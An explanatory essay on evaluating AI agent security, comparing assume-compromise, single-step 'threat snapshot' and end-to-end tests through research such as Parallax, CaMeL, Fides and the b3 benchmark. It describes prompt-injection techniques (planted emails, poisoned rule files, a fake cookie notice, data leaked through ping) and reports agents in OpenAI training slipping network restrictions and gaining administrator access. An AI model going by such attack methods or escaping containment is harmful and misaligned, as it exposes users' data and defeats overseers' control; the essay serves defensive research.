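# Whether security evaluations of AI agents should include the model in the loop

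## What an agent security test can include

An AI agent is a language model that works in repeated steps, together with the software that gives it input and carries out its actions. Agents write code, browse the web and manage email for their users, which requires access to files, accounts and passwords. Anyone who can influence an agent can therefore reach some of what its user can reach. Security evaluations measure how far that influence extends. Evaluators must also decide whether to run the language model, the least predictable part of the system, during the test. This choice rarely comes up with ordinary software.

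Some evaluators take the model out and test the software around it. Some test the model alone, on a single decision. Others attack the complete running system through the model and look at what happens. The differences are easiest to see in the loop that every agent runs.

### The agent loop

The harness is everything in an agent except the model: prompts, tools, memory, parsers, permission checks and the control loop. A tool is a program that the agent can run with stated arguments, for example to write a file or send an email. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

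The loop starts when a request arrives. The harness assembles a context, the whole text that the model will receive, from the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, stored notes about the user, the conversation so far and the new request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Before appending the user's message, Codex adds one message that sets out file permissions and network access and another that gives the current folder.

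The model then turns the context into either text for the user or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness parses the output, executes the call and appends the result to the context. The model then produces its next output from the longer context. A run usually ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, though many harnesses also stop after a maximum number of steps.

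Some harnesses have an enforcement layer, such as code that blocks the agent from forwarding private files. It allows or blocks an action after the model proposes it and before it is carried out. Writing "Never forward private files" in the prompt is not enforcement. Pirch and colleagues point out that security guidance in the prompt works only through the model, so text that enters the context later can override it. An enforcement layer can cover some tools and not others. The sandbox that Codex supplies, for example, applies only to its own shell tool, and tools from outside servers have to provide their own guardrails.

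*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) describes the agent loop mathematically. The model is a function from contexts to outputs, and four other functions make up the rest of the agent. One builds the first context from the request, one turns each output into the next context (running any tool calls on the way), one determines whether to stop, and one formats the final answer. In this description the model is stateless. It retains nothing between calls, so any information it uses from earlier steps has to be in the current context. Codex works this way and resends the whole conversation with every call.

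Statelessness affects testing in two ways. Hostile text that enters the context at one step is still there at the next, unless the harness shortens or removes it. A tester can also save the context at any point in a run and give it to a model later without running the agent.

### An email with instructions in it

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise her unread mail. One message, from a stranger, contains instructions to forward a private file to the stranger's address. The harness fetches the message and puts it in the context with the user's request. The model produces a tool call that would send the file. A permission check, this agent's enforcement layer, then allows or blocks the call.

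The example closely follows one in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, but adds the permission check. Commercial products have also been vulnerable to this kind of attack. Microsoft has issued an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-32711, for an email-based attack on one of its products.

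The stranger's text is a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in material an agent reads so that the model will follow the attacker's instructions. Many researchers call this "indirect" prompt injection to distinguish it from hostile text that the user types in directly. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls it agent hijacking. The attack can work because the harness combines trusted instructions and untrusted data into one input, and current models do not reliably tell them apart.

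### What each test keeps live

An end-to-end test runs the whole agent. A component test examines one part while the other parts are absent, fixed or simulated. The two kinds relevant here are the assume-compromise test and the single-step test.

| Stage of the email example | Assume-compromise test | Single-step test | End-to-end test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger's message reaches the context | Absent | The tester writes the context in advance | Live |
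| The model responds to the context | The tester supplies the harmful call | Live | Live |
| The permission check rules on the call | Live | Absent | Live |
| The file leaves, or doesn't | Live, simulated or inferred from the ruling | Absent; the tester scores the model's output | Live, usually in a test mailbox |

In an assume-compromise test, the tester removes the agent's model and sends harmful actions straight to the enforcement layer. The name comes from *Parallax* (2026), which proposes a security architecture for agents. Its test program injects tool calls as though an attacker already had complete control of the model. For the email assistant, the tester would write the forwarding call by hand, without needing a hostile email, and record whether the check stopped it. Such a test can still involve another model. The enforcement layer in *Parallax* uses a second language model to evaluate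 ambiguous actions, and that model stayed active during the tests and decided the outcome of about a quarter of them.

In a related method called replay, the tester runs recorded or fixed model outputs through the harness in place of a live model. This can test the parser and the control loop as well as the permission check.

A single-step test gives the model one prepared context containing an attack and scores its next output. The tester writes out the user's request, the tool descriptions and the stranger's message as if the harness had just fetched it, then checks whether the model proposes to forward the file. Bazinska and colleagues call their formal version of this test a threat snapshot. Shi and colleagues also evaluated the model directly, and note that deployed versions of Gemini have further guardrails that affect how often such attacks succeed in practice.

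In an end-to-end test, the tester places the attack where a real attacker could, then runs the live model and harness through to the outcome. If the attack is an email from a stranger, the tester sends the email and does nothing the stranger couldn't do. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest of this kind, in which 839 participants wrote hostile emails to a simulated assistant. An entry succeeded only if the email got into the model's context, the defences failed to detect it, and the model called the sending tool with the right arguments. At the two harder levels, the email also had to be among the ten messages returned by a search of the mailbox. The mailbox was synthetic and the user's request was fixed at each level. A test can be end-to-end in such an artificial setting because the term refers to how much of the path the attack has to travel.

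Some tests combine a prepared starting point with a live run. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) is a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In early trials, one model often failed to find the web page containing the attack, so the researchers could not learn how it would behave there. They added a setting that starts the agent on that page and leaves the rest of the run live. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* that the starting state changes what a test establishes.

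### Attack success, attempts and adaptation

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal under a stated rule for counting attempts. These rules vary so much that two equal rates may have very little in common. Shi and colleagues count a success when the model's output contains the attacker's function call in the correct format and with the private data in it, even if no data leaves the system. *RedTeamCUA* uses scripts to check whether the harm took place in the test environment, and counts an attack as successful if any of three runs succeeds. Google's technical report on *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives the highest rate that any of its prompt injections achieved. Ge and colleagues observe that one benchmark's rate depends on whether the total number of attacks includes outputs that the software failed to parse.

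The attempt rate is the share of attacks in which the agent starts to pursue the attacker's goal, whether or not it finishes. It can be far higher than the success rate. On *RedTeamCUA*, agents built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had an average success rate of 66% and an attempt rate of 92%. For attacks that tried to steal files through a file-sharing site, the success rate was zero and the attempt rate was 73%. *RedTeamCUA* attributes such gaps to the agents' limited ability, since stealing a file takes several steps, while changing or deleting one may take a single command. A different language model judged whether the agent had made an attempt, so the attempt rate also depends on that model's judgments.

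In the email example, the success rate counts runs in which the file reached the stranger. The attempt rate also counts runs in which the model proposed to forward the file but got the address wrong or a permission check blocked it. A perfect check would reduce the success rate to zero but could leave the attempt rate unchanged.

Both measures depend on how good the attacks are. Attackers can use a fixed attack, which is the same for every target, or an adaptive one, which they revise in response to how the system under test behaves. CAISI compared the two on an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a simulated office, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks against the same model. On the remaining tasks, the strongest new attack succeeded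 81% of the time.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software that runs the model randomly samples one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Two runs on the same context can therefore produce different tokens at any step.

An operator can turn off the random drawing of tokens by setting the temperature parameter to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token, but outputs from hosted models still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes most of this variation to changes in how busy the server is. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Because computers round as they go,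 the order affects the total. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) as 0.1. The discrepancies inside a model are usually much smaller, but they can still change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, and the model then generates the rest of the text from a different word.

In an agent the divergence spreads further, because a different tool call returns a different result, which changes the next context. With the same mailbox and the same request, the email assistant might summarise the stranger's message harmlessly in one run and propose to forward the file in the next. Evaluators usually repeat the test for this reason. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt a "trial" and recommends running several. Repetition also matters because an attacker who can make many attempts has more chances to succeed. *Pandora's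 Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) treats the randomness as extra bits of input, and fixing those bits would in theory make the agent deterministic. A tester who rents a model over the internet cannot fully do this, because they do not control the load on the provider's server.

A permission check written as ordinary code always gives the same decision on the same call if its rules and data stay the same, but a check that consults a language model may decide differently from one run to the next. *Parallax* attributes four of the legitimate actions blocked in its tests to this variation, and warns that those blocks might not recur in another run.

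### Three claims a test may support

A finding about the email assistant could mean that its code has a flaw, such as a permission check that inspects attachments but ignores text pasted into the body of a message. That flaw would exist whichever model the developer connected. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes a related distinction among known vulnerabilities in software built around language models. Its dataset has 41 vulnerabilities that are triggered by a model's action and 75 that need no such action.

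A finding could also mean that an attacker can steer the model. Bazinska and colleagues define a model as having this weakness if an attacker who controls part of the context can manipulate its output or change the course of the run. They prefer to call it an insecure feature rather than a bug to be patched, because it comes from the model's ability to follow plain-language instructions, which also makes the model useful.

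The most specific claim is that an attacker can make a particular deployed agent cause a specified harm. The claim applies to one model in one harness, with particular settings and permissions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that getting a model to write something unsafe is not equivalent to getting an agent to send an unauthorised email. It recommends that evaluations specify the protected asset, the attacker's goal, the allowed actions and the criteria for success. Anthropic separates the transcript of a run from its outcome for a similar reason. An assistant's final message may say that it forwarded a file when no email was sent.

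Some of these claims can be true while others are false. If the model proposes to forward the file every time and the check blocks it every time, an attacker can steer the model, but the file is not sent. If the check has a gap but no attacker has managed to get the model to propose an action that the gap would let through, the code has a flaw, but nobody has demonstrated the harm. Even if the check has a gap and an attacker can steer the model, the call the model produces may not be one the check would miss. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes the general problem that well-supported steps do not automatically add up to a well-supported chain.

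*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies the theory of educational and psychological testing to machine learning, starts validation by specifying what someone means to infer from a score. Evaluators of AI agents disagree about which test supports which inference. They dispute whether blocking a call that the tester wrote by hand is evidence that the deployed assistant is safe, how much a model's response to one prepared context reveals about a complete run, and what can be concluded about the permission check when an end-to-end attack fails, since the attack may never have reached it.

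## The case for leaving the model out

Even if an email assistant refuses a thousand times to forward a private file, its developer can't rule out that a differently worded email would work, because nothing in the software forces the model to refuse. Evaluators who leave the model out therefore assume that an attacker will eventually control it, and they test what the rest of the agent would then allow. If the agent's permission check blocks every harmful tool call, the file won't be forwarded, however the model responds to the attacker's email.

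*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from institutions including Google, Nvidia and several universities, makes this argument at length. It notes that attackers repeatedly beat the defences researchers built into image-recognition models, and have since done the same to language models with little more effort. The paper therefore proposes treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing every security rule in the software around it. So under its definition, no violation has occurred if the software blocks a prohibited action before it runs.

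### An idea from operating systems

The reasoning is much older than language models. To open a file, a program on an ordinary computer has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks the program's permissions, then opens the file or returns an error. Kernel developers expect some programs to be malicious, so they build the kernel to handle any request safely, including requests that no legitimate program would make.

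In 2003 the computer scientists Provos, Friedl and Honeyman applied the same principle inside a single program, OpenSSH, which is used to log in to remote computers. They split it into two processes. One handles data from the network, where an attack is most likely, and has few privileges. The other, called the monitor, controls logins and communicates with the first through a defined interface. An attacker who takes over the network-facing process still can't perform the monitor's privileged operations. *Parallax* applies this design, called privilege separation, to agents. The language model reads the hostile text, so it belongs in the process without privileges, and the enforcement layer takes the place of the monitor.

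A tester can test a monitor without a working exploit by sending it any request that a hijacked process might send and looking at the response. The assume-compromise test applies the same method to an agent.

Testing without the model can find flaws like one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but it ran the network command ping without asking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how text planted in a code file could get the agent to read secret keys and leak them through the address lookup that ping performs. The mistake was in the list of approved commands, so a tester could have found it by submitting the command directly, with any model connected or none.

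Fixing a mistake like this also gives a kind of assurance that retraining a model does not. If the developer removes a permission and the enforcement code works correctly, the change cannot make any new action possible for the agent. This result still applies when the developer connects a different model.

### 280 harmful actions

The fullest test of this kind is in *Parallax*, which the independent researcher Joel Fokou published in April 2026. His agent runs the language model in a process that can propose actions but cannot carry them out. A second process checks each proposal in up to four stages. Fixed rules come first, then a pattern matcher running alongside a small classifier, then a separate language model that receives only the proposed action, and finally a human.

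Fokou first tested his attacks on three live models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. He ran each without protection, with safety instructions in the prompt, and with the full enforcement layer. No model proposed a harmful action in any configuration, so the tests could not show whether the protections worked. In a brief manual test, a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, complied with harmful requests, and Fokou took this as evidence that it is realistic to assume a fully compromised model.

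The zeros in Fokou's live runs may reflect the attacks used as much as the models' resistance to them. The agent CAISI tested looked far safer before testers developed attacks specifically for it, and we can't tell from Fokou's runs what a similar effort would have achieved.

He then removed the agent's model and injected 280 harmful actions directly, along with 50 legitimate ones such as installing a software package or sending an ordinary email. In the default configuration, the enforcement layer blocked 277 of the harmful actions and none of the legitimate ones. In the maximum-security configuration, it blocked all the harmful actions but also 18 of the legitimate ones, a 36% false positive rate.

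The two configurations differ in how they use the classifier. The classifier was trained on prompt injections and harmless text, not agent actions, and it often mistook ordinary file contents and email bodies for attacks. It caused 14 of the 18 false positives. The default configuration exempts seven types of action from the classifier and sends them to the checking model. That model let through the three attacks that succeeded: deleting a temporary file, sending data to a plausible web address, and running a command that lists the system's settings. Each action could be harmless or harmful depending on the task, but the checking model had no information about the task. Fokou withheld it so that hostile text in the conversation could not influence the verdict.

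*Parallax* compares these numbers with a 100% attack success rate for an agent with no enforcement layer. That baseline is 100% by construction, because an injected action always runs when nothing can stop it. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how often an attacker could get a model to propose such an action.

The 277 also partly measures how well Fokou fixed failures he had already found. In early tests, the rules did not cover password files, system files or the agent's own internal files. He added rules for these files, added 17 patterns to the pattern matcher, which now has 37, and then reported the improved system's results. Security teams normally work this way, but a fresh set of attacks would have been a harder test.

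The finding of zero false positives calls for similar caution. If the enforcement layer wrongly blocked 6% of legitimate actions, roughly one in twenty tests of 50 actions each would still show no blocks. The classifier's 14 mistakes also involved only four types of action, all of which the default configuration exempts.

Finally, the checking model's verdicts can vary between runs, so repeating the default test might not give exactly 277. The paper's breakdown of which stage blocked each attack adds up to 280, not the default run's 277. The checking model probably made a larger share of the decisions in the default run than the roughly one quarter shown in the breakdown, because seven more types of action went to it.

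### Twelve scripts in place of a browser agent

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) left the model out of its evaluation because the available attacks were too weak. The system restricts agents that use a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks is nearly useless because clicking the same spot on the screen might open an email on one page and delete it on another. CELLMATE instead checks the requests the browser sends to the website, where adding a login key and posting a comment look different.

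Meng and colleagues first reran WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections against browser agents. Its fixed attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% against the other four models. Because so few attacks succeeded, testing the defence against them would have revealed little, and this problem grows as developers train models to resist known attacks. They therefore wrote 12 scripts, one for each of WASP's attacker goals on GitLab, a code-hosting site. Each script performs the steps a completely hijacked agent would take to achieve that goal, such as deleting a project or giving the attacker access to it.

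The user's two tasks were to comment on an issue (a problem report) and to upvote one. A language model read the task descriptions and correctly chose permissions to read and write issues. With those permissions in force, CELLMATE blocked all 12 scripts.

All 12 goals need actions outside the permissions, so a correct implementation should stop every one. The result is good evidence that the implementation works on these requests. It doesn't cover the other nine goals in WASP, which are on Reddit and mostly involve phishing and harassment. In those cases, the harm comes from the wording of a comment the agent posts, and the user may have permitted it to post comments. Meng and colleagues left these cases out and say that a permission system can't prevent the misuse of actions it allows.

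A model still chose the permissions, but it had not read any hostile text. On a larger set of 209 shopping, travel and coding tasks, three models chose exactly the right permissions between 94% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of site. Some of the mistakes granted more permissions than the task needed. The 12 scripts could not expose such a mistake because the model chose the right permissions for both tasks.

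### What can hold whatever the model outputs

A set of test actions covers only the actions in it, but some designs aim for a guarantee about every action. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) groups CaMeL with Parallax as part of a wider move to enforce boundaries through a system's structure instead of its prompts.

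CaMeL uses two models. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise her unread mail and send the summary to her manager. Before the agent fetches anything, the privileged model writes a short program that fetches the mail, has it summarised, and sends the summary to the manager. The privileged model never reads the mail. The quarantined model reads the mail and writes the summary but has no access to tools. A stranger's message can therefore corrupt the summary, but it can't add a step that forwards a private file.

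*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include two of CaMeL's creators, calls this property control flow integrity. The privileged model fixes which tools run, in what order and under what conditions, and nothing the quarantined model outputs can change that structure. The property does not protect the data that passes through the program. If the program sends a report to whatever address appears in an email, whoever wrote the email chooses the recipient. As a second defence, CaMeL's software for running the program tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call, so protection of the data depends on the quality of the policy.

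Foerster and colleagues demonstrated the gap by adapting the design, without such policies, to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model had included a step for closing cookie notices, as it does for most web tasks. In an attack they call branch steering, the researchers placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The model that reads the screen classified it as real, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site using only actions from the original program.

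CaMeL also assumes less than a full compromise. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that CaMeL treats the user's own request as trusted. If the user pastes in hostile text, the privileged model reads it and may write a harmful program, which only the policies can then stop. Fokou's threat model, in contrast, assumes that all of the agent's reasoning may be compromised.

Information-flow control bases its security guarantee on labels attached to data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a system that gives each piece of data one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. Combined data keeps the restrictions of all its sources. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read text based on both. A model's output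 gets the combined labels of everything in its context, because nobody can yet determine precisely which inputs influenced it.

Ordinary code then applies two rules. A consequential tool call may run only if everything that influenced it is trusted, and data may go only to people who are allowed to read it. Once a stranger's email enters the context, the context is untrusted, and the code blocks any call to forward a file, whatever the model outputs. Fides can avoid blocking every later consequential call by keeping the email in a variable that the main model passes along without reading.

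Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. The property requires that any sequence of steps the agent might perform, if run on two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secrets, produces the same public data in both cases. The steps therefore cannot copy a secret into a public place. The property does not cover the choice of steps. If an agent sends a harmless email only when a secret file mentions a merger, the email's arrival reveals that the file mentions one. Preventing this would mean forbidding almost any public action after the agent reads something secret, which the researchers consider too restrictive.

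The researchers tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. An ordinary agent built on GPT-4o let 152 injections succeed. With both kinds of rule in force, no injection got either the ordinary agent or Fides to break the rules as written. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded three successes against Fides, but the researchers inspected such cases by hand and did not count them. Across the tested agents, the cases they discounted included actions that the rules allow, such as Slack messages without links, and attacks that changed a text without changing what the agent did.

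The rules also blocked a lot of legitimate work. This table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

### Harm that an action check can miss

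A check that examines one call at a time has trouble with actions that are harmful only in context. A call that forwards a contract at the user's request may be identical to one that steals it for a stranger. If an agent writes a harmful script in one step and runs it in the next, *Parallax* checks the command that runs the script but not the script's contents. Defenders reply that the enforcement layer can have more information without relying on the agent's model. Labels record whether a stranger's text could have influenced the call, and a human can decide unclear cases.

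Plain text is harder to control, since an agent that summarises documents has to be able to write summaries. Tallam and Miller describe a document containing an instruction that the summary repeats and the human reader then carries out, without any tool call breaking a rule. Costa and colleagues give the milder example of an email that makes the summary empty. Fokou excludes harmful text and manipulation of the user from his threat model and leaves them to the model's training and filters.

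Defenders respond to attacks that use permitted actions by permitting less, which requires someone to anticipate each limit. Meng and colleagues describe a shopping agent that could have a $50 spending limit but would also need a limit of one purchase, because an attacker could otherwise make two purchases of $49.

The most common objection is that a real attacker has to get the model to make the tool call, and an assume-compromise test doesn't test whether they can. Blocking 277 of 280 calls doesn't mean an attacker has about a 1% chance of success, because the chance could be far lower if the model almost never proposes such calls, or far higher if the three that got through are easy to elicit. The test also can't show a developer with ten gaps to close which one attackers are likely to reach first.

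Defenders accept this but argue against relying on a probability that is low today. Attackers improve their methods, developers switch to cheaper models, and a model that refuses on one run may comply on the next. *Parallax* calls its enforcement layer insurance, and people insure houses without knowing the chance of a fire. The argument is a convincing reason to build the layer, but estimating risk requires measurements of the model as well as the block rate.

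A tester can also overlook the action that matters. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards switched off, agents used a shared service for downloading software packages to get around their network restrictions. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them. Critics of containment conclude that a capable enough model will escape any containment.

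*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the principles were sound but the implementation was incomplete. The restrictions covered direct connections, but the package service could make requests on the agents' behalf, so some traffic was never properly checked. That is a fair defence of the principles, but it exposes a weakness of the test. A tester who tried only forbidden direct connections would presumably have seen the restrictions work.

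The remaining complaint is lost usefulness, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks at comparable task performance. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, also finds CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but with the largest loss of usefulness on four of five models. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.5% to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. PromptArmor, a filter, let 7.5% of attacks succeed and kept task completion at 90%.

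Results can also depend heavily on how a defense is adapted. *INFUSE* (2026) applied CaMeL's principle to an agent's shell commands and found almost no change in attack success. The paper limits that conclusion to its own version, which did not reproduce all of CaMeL.

Defenders answer that much of the loss comes from immature engineering. CaMeL's privileged model must write its program before any tool returns a result, so it needs to know in advance what the results will look like. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) treats this as a one-time task of adding better tool descriptions. Foerster and colleagues raised the number of computer tasks completed within three attempts from 11 to 35 out of 60, mainly by teaching the privileged model to plan for more situations. Replacing GPT-4o with o1 raised Fides's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

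Better engineering won't recover every task. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Costa and colleagues count most of Fides's failures on such tasks as correct behaviour, because an agent allowed to follow any instruction in an untrusted file will also follow an attacker's.

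## The case for testing the model at a single decision

A developer building an email assistant has to choose a model as well as a permission check. Suppose one candidate model proposes to forward private files ten times as often as another. An assume-compromise test gives both the same result, because the tester supplies the harmful calls by hand. A single-step test, which scores each model's response to a prepared attack, can measure the difference.

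Bazinska and colleagues make the fullest case for this method. A single-step test gives every model the same text, whereas in a live run two models may take different paths and encounter the attack in different contexts or not at all. The tester also doesn't have to build a whole agent with simulated tools and run it from start to finish for every scenario. The result is easier to interpret, too. When a full agent leaks a file, the tester can't tell from the leak alone whether the model followed an attacker's instructions or the developer granted a permission they shouldn't have.

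Failed attacks are just as hard to interpret. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, consider a poisoned document planted among a research assistant's files. If the attack fails, the search may have missed the document, a ranking step may have discarded it, or the model may have read the instruction and ignored it. They therefore inserted attacks directly into the search results that the summarising model receives. Their reason for skipping the search also supports single-step testing, although their own test left the rest of the agent running.

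### Inside a threat snapshot

Bazinska and colleagues explain their version of the test, the threat snapshot, with a coding assistant. The assistant reads rule files, which tell it how a project's code should look. An attacker has tampered with one of these files so that the assistant will add a malicious package to the code it writes. The tester turns this threat into a snapshot in four steps:

1. Describe the agent and choose the moment of the attack. Here the assistant is about to work on some code, and the rule file is already in its context.
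2. Write out the full context for that moment without the attack: the developer's instructions, the tool definitions, the message history and the project files, with a placeholder for the poisoned file.
3. Define an insertion function, which takes any attack text and puts it in the placeholder. The tester can then try thousands of attacks on the same context.
4. Define a scoring function, which rates the model's output from 0 to 1 by how close it comes to the attacker's goal. In this example, another language model judges whether the assistant added the package or planned to.

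The snapshot also records how the attack arrives and what it is for, so testers can check which kinds of threat a set of snapshots covers.

Nobody installs the package during the test. A plan to add it counts toward the score, so the score is closer to an attempt rate than to a rate of completed attacks.

Bazinska and colleagues define a successful exploit as one where the output from the poisoned context differs from the normal output. Taken literally, this would include harmless changes in wording, which a model that samples its words at random can also produce from a clean context. The scoring function determines which differences count, so it matters more than the formal definition suggests.

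### A long attack as a chain of snapshots

Many attacks succeed only if the model makes several decisions in the attacker's favor. Bazinska and colleagues argue that snapshots can still represent these attacks. Because a model call is stateless, the full context for a step includes everything that earlier steps contributed. A tester can therefore represent a long attack as a chain of snapshots, one for each decision the attacker needs.

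The paper's example is a trading system with two agents. A research agent reads the web and writes reports, and a trading agent reads the reports and can buy shares. An attacker who controls a web page needs two steps to succeed, and a separate snapshot tests each one. The first tests whether the page can get the attacker's text into a report. The second tests whether a report containing an attack can make the trading agent buy shares.

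The argument from statelessness is sound within its limits, but combining the scores is difficult. Bazinska and colleagues propose using the lowest score in the chain, which they call a lower bound on the overall risk because the attacker may have other routes. But if a route has two steps and each score is a probability of 0.5, the chance of both steps succeeding is 0.25, while the lowest score is still 0.5. The lowest score is therefore an upper bound for that route. Other routes could raise the total risk above it, but the two snapshots don't show whether they do.

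A correct calculation needs the probability of reaching each state, but a snapshot takes the state as given. Another example is a conversation in which the attacker escalates from innocent questions to a dangerous request. For the later snapshots, the tester fills in the earlier replies that a model would be expected to give during a successful attack. A model that would never have written those replies still gets a score for what it does after them.

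Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) partly solve this problem in a Google DeepMind report, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They also score only the model's first turn after the attack, but the tested model generates the steps that lead up to that turn. They rerun those steps until the tool calls match a planned sequence. The model therefore produces the context itself, although the results don't show how often it would do so without reruns.

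The harness affects the later contexts too. It may shorten the history, remove the hostile text or return an error that leads the model to try something else. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that a snapshot cannot show how likely a search is to return the poisoned document. They also say that models weak in a single step will be weak in longer attacks, and they treat this as a bound on the security of the system. That is plausible for the model, but the agent built around it may be much safer than the model alone.

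*SecureGARD* (2026) tested five models on the tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, using the same harness for each, which checks the agent's actions against explicit rules. No attack succeeded with any of the models, while their completion rates for legitimate tasks ranged from 23% to 61% without attacks. A developer using that harness would have learned little about these attacks from ranking the models by resistance. The ranking would matter if the rules had a gap.

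### The b3 benchmark

Bazinska and colleagues used threat snapshots to build a benchmark called b3, short for "backbone breaker". It covers ten invented applications, including a travel planner, a legal assistant and a shopping agent, each at three levels of defence. The first level has minimal security instructions in the prompt. The second has stronger instructions and, in some cases, additional harmless text around the attack. The third uses the first level's prompt but has the same model judge its own output. If the judge finds a violation, the score is set to zero, according to Lakera, the security company where most of the researchers worked.

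The attacks came from an online game. Its 947 players each received one of seven models at random and tried to make the applications misbehave, getting a score after every attempt. They produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 scored above 75 out of 100. The researchers reran those successful attacks on all seven models, averaged the results and kept the best seven for each application and level. That left 210 attacks, about 0.1% of the total.

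This selection favours attacks that work on many models, since an attack that defeats only one gets a low average score. The researchers ran two separate checks for whether this distorted the ranking. Choosing one attack per model preserved most of the ranking, and leaving out each attack when scoring the model it was written against didn't change it at all. The quality of the attacks mattered more. The 210 chosen attacks had an average score of 0.56, compared with 0.18 for the weaker ones the researchers released publicly.

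The benchmark runs each application's 21 attacks five times at each of the three levels, producing 3,150 scored outputs per model. The final vulnerability score averages the five repeats, then the attacks, then the 30 snapshots. An output can earn partial credit, so the score is not an attack success rate. A score of 0.5 could mean that half the attacks succeeded completely or that every attack earned half credit.

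An average can also make a model look safer than it is. If one attack in 21 worked every time and the other 20 never did, the score would be below 0.05, but an attacker needs only one that works. When the researchers recalculated the ranking using only the best attack on each snapshot, it changed little. The average therefore seems good enough for comparing models, though it is a poor estimate of what a determined attacker could do.

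Bazinska and colleagues tested 34 models from 2025 and earlier. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most secure, with or without reasoning (intermediate working that a model writes before it answers). Turning reasoning on lowered the vulnerability score of most models that offered the choice. The exceptions were two of the smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano. The researchers note that the improvement with reasoning contradicts the conclusions from an earlier large public attack contest.

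Model size made surprisingly little difference. Without reasoning, larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family, and sometimes did worse. With reasoning, larger models did modestly better, with most of the gain between the tiny models and the next size up.

Models with private weights generally did better than those anyone can download. However, a company that sells access to a model may run its own safeguards around it, which an outside tester can't remove. The downloadable models ran without such safeguards in the tests, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the models from the protections around them.

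### Attacks that go out of date

A fixed set of attacks lets testers compare models, but only for a while. Kurakin and colleagues report that the fixed attacks in early benchmarks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. By autumn 2026, attacks carried over from a public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

New attacks still worked in a test by Kurakin and colleagues, who built 100 scenarios in which the attacker's goal is a harmless but irrelevant tool call, such as logging a health reading during a tutoring task. A model can't pass by recognising that the requested action is dangerous, so the test measures whether it follows instructions from the wrong source. Teams of AI agents wrote attacks, scored them against the target model and shared notes on what worked. All the tested models were much less resistant to attacks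 from more capable agents.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measures a similar gap for defended agents. With one small model, Qwen3-4B, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the strongest adaptive attack. The comparison used only 40 cases already known to be vulnerable, so the difference is more informative than either rate.

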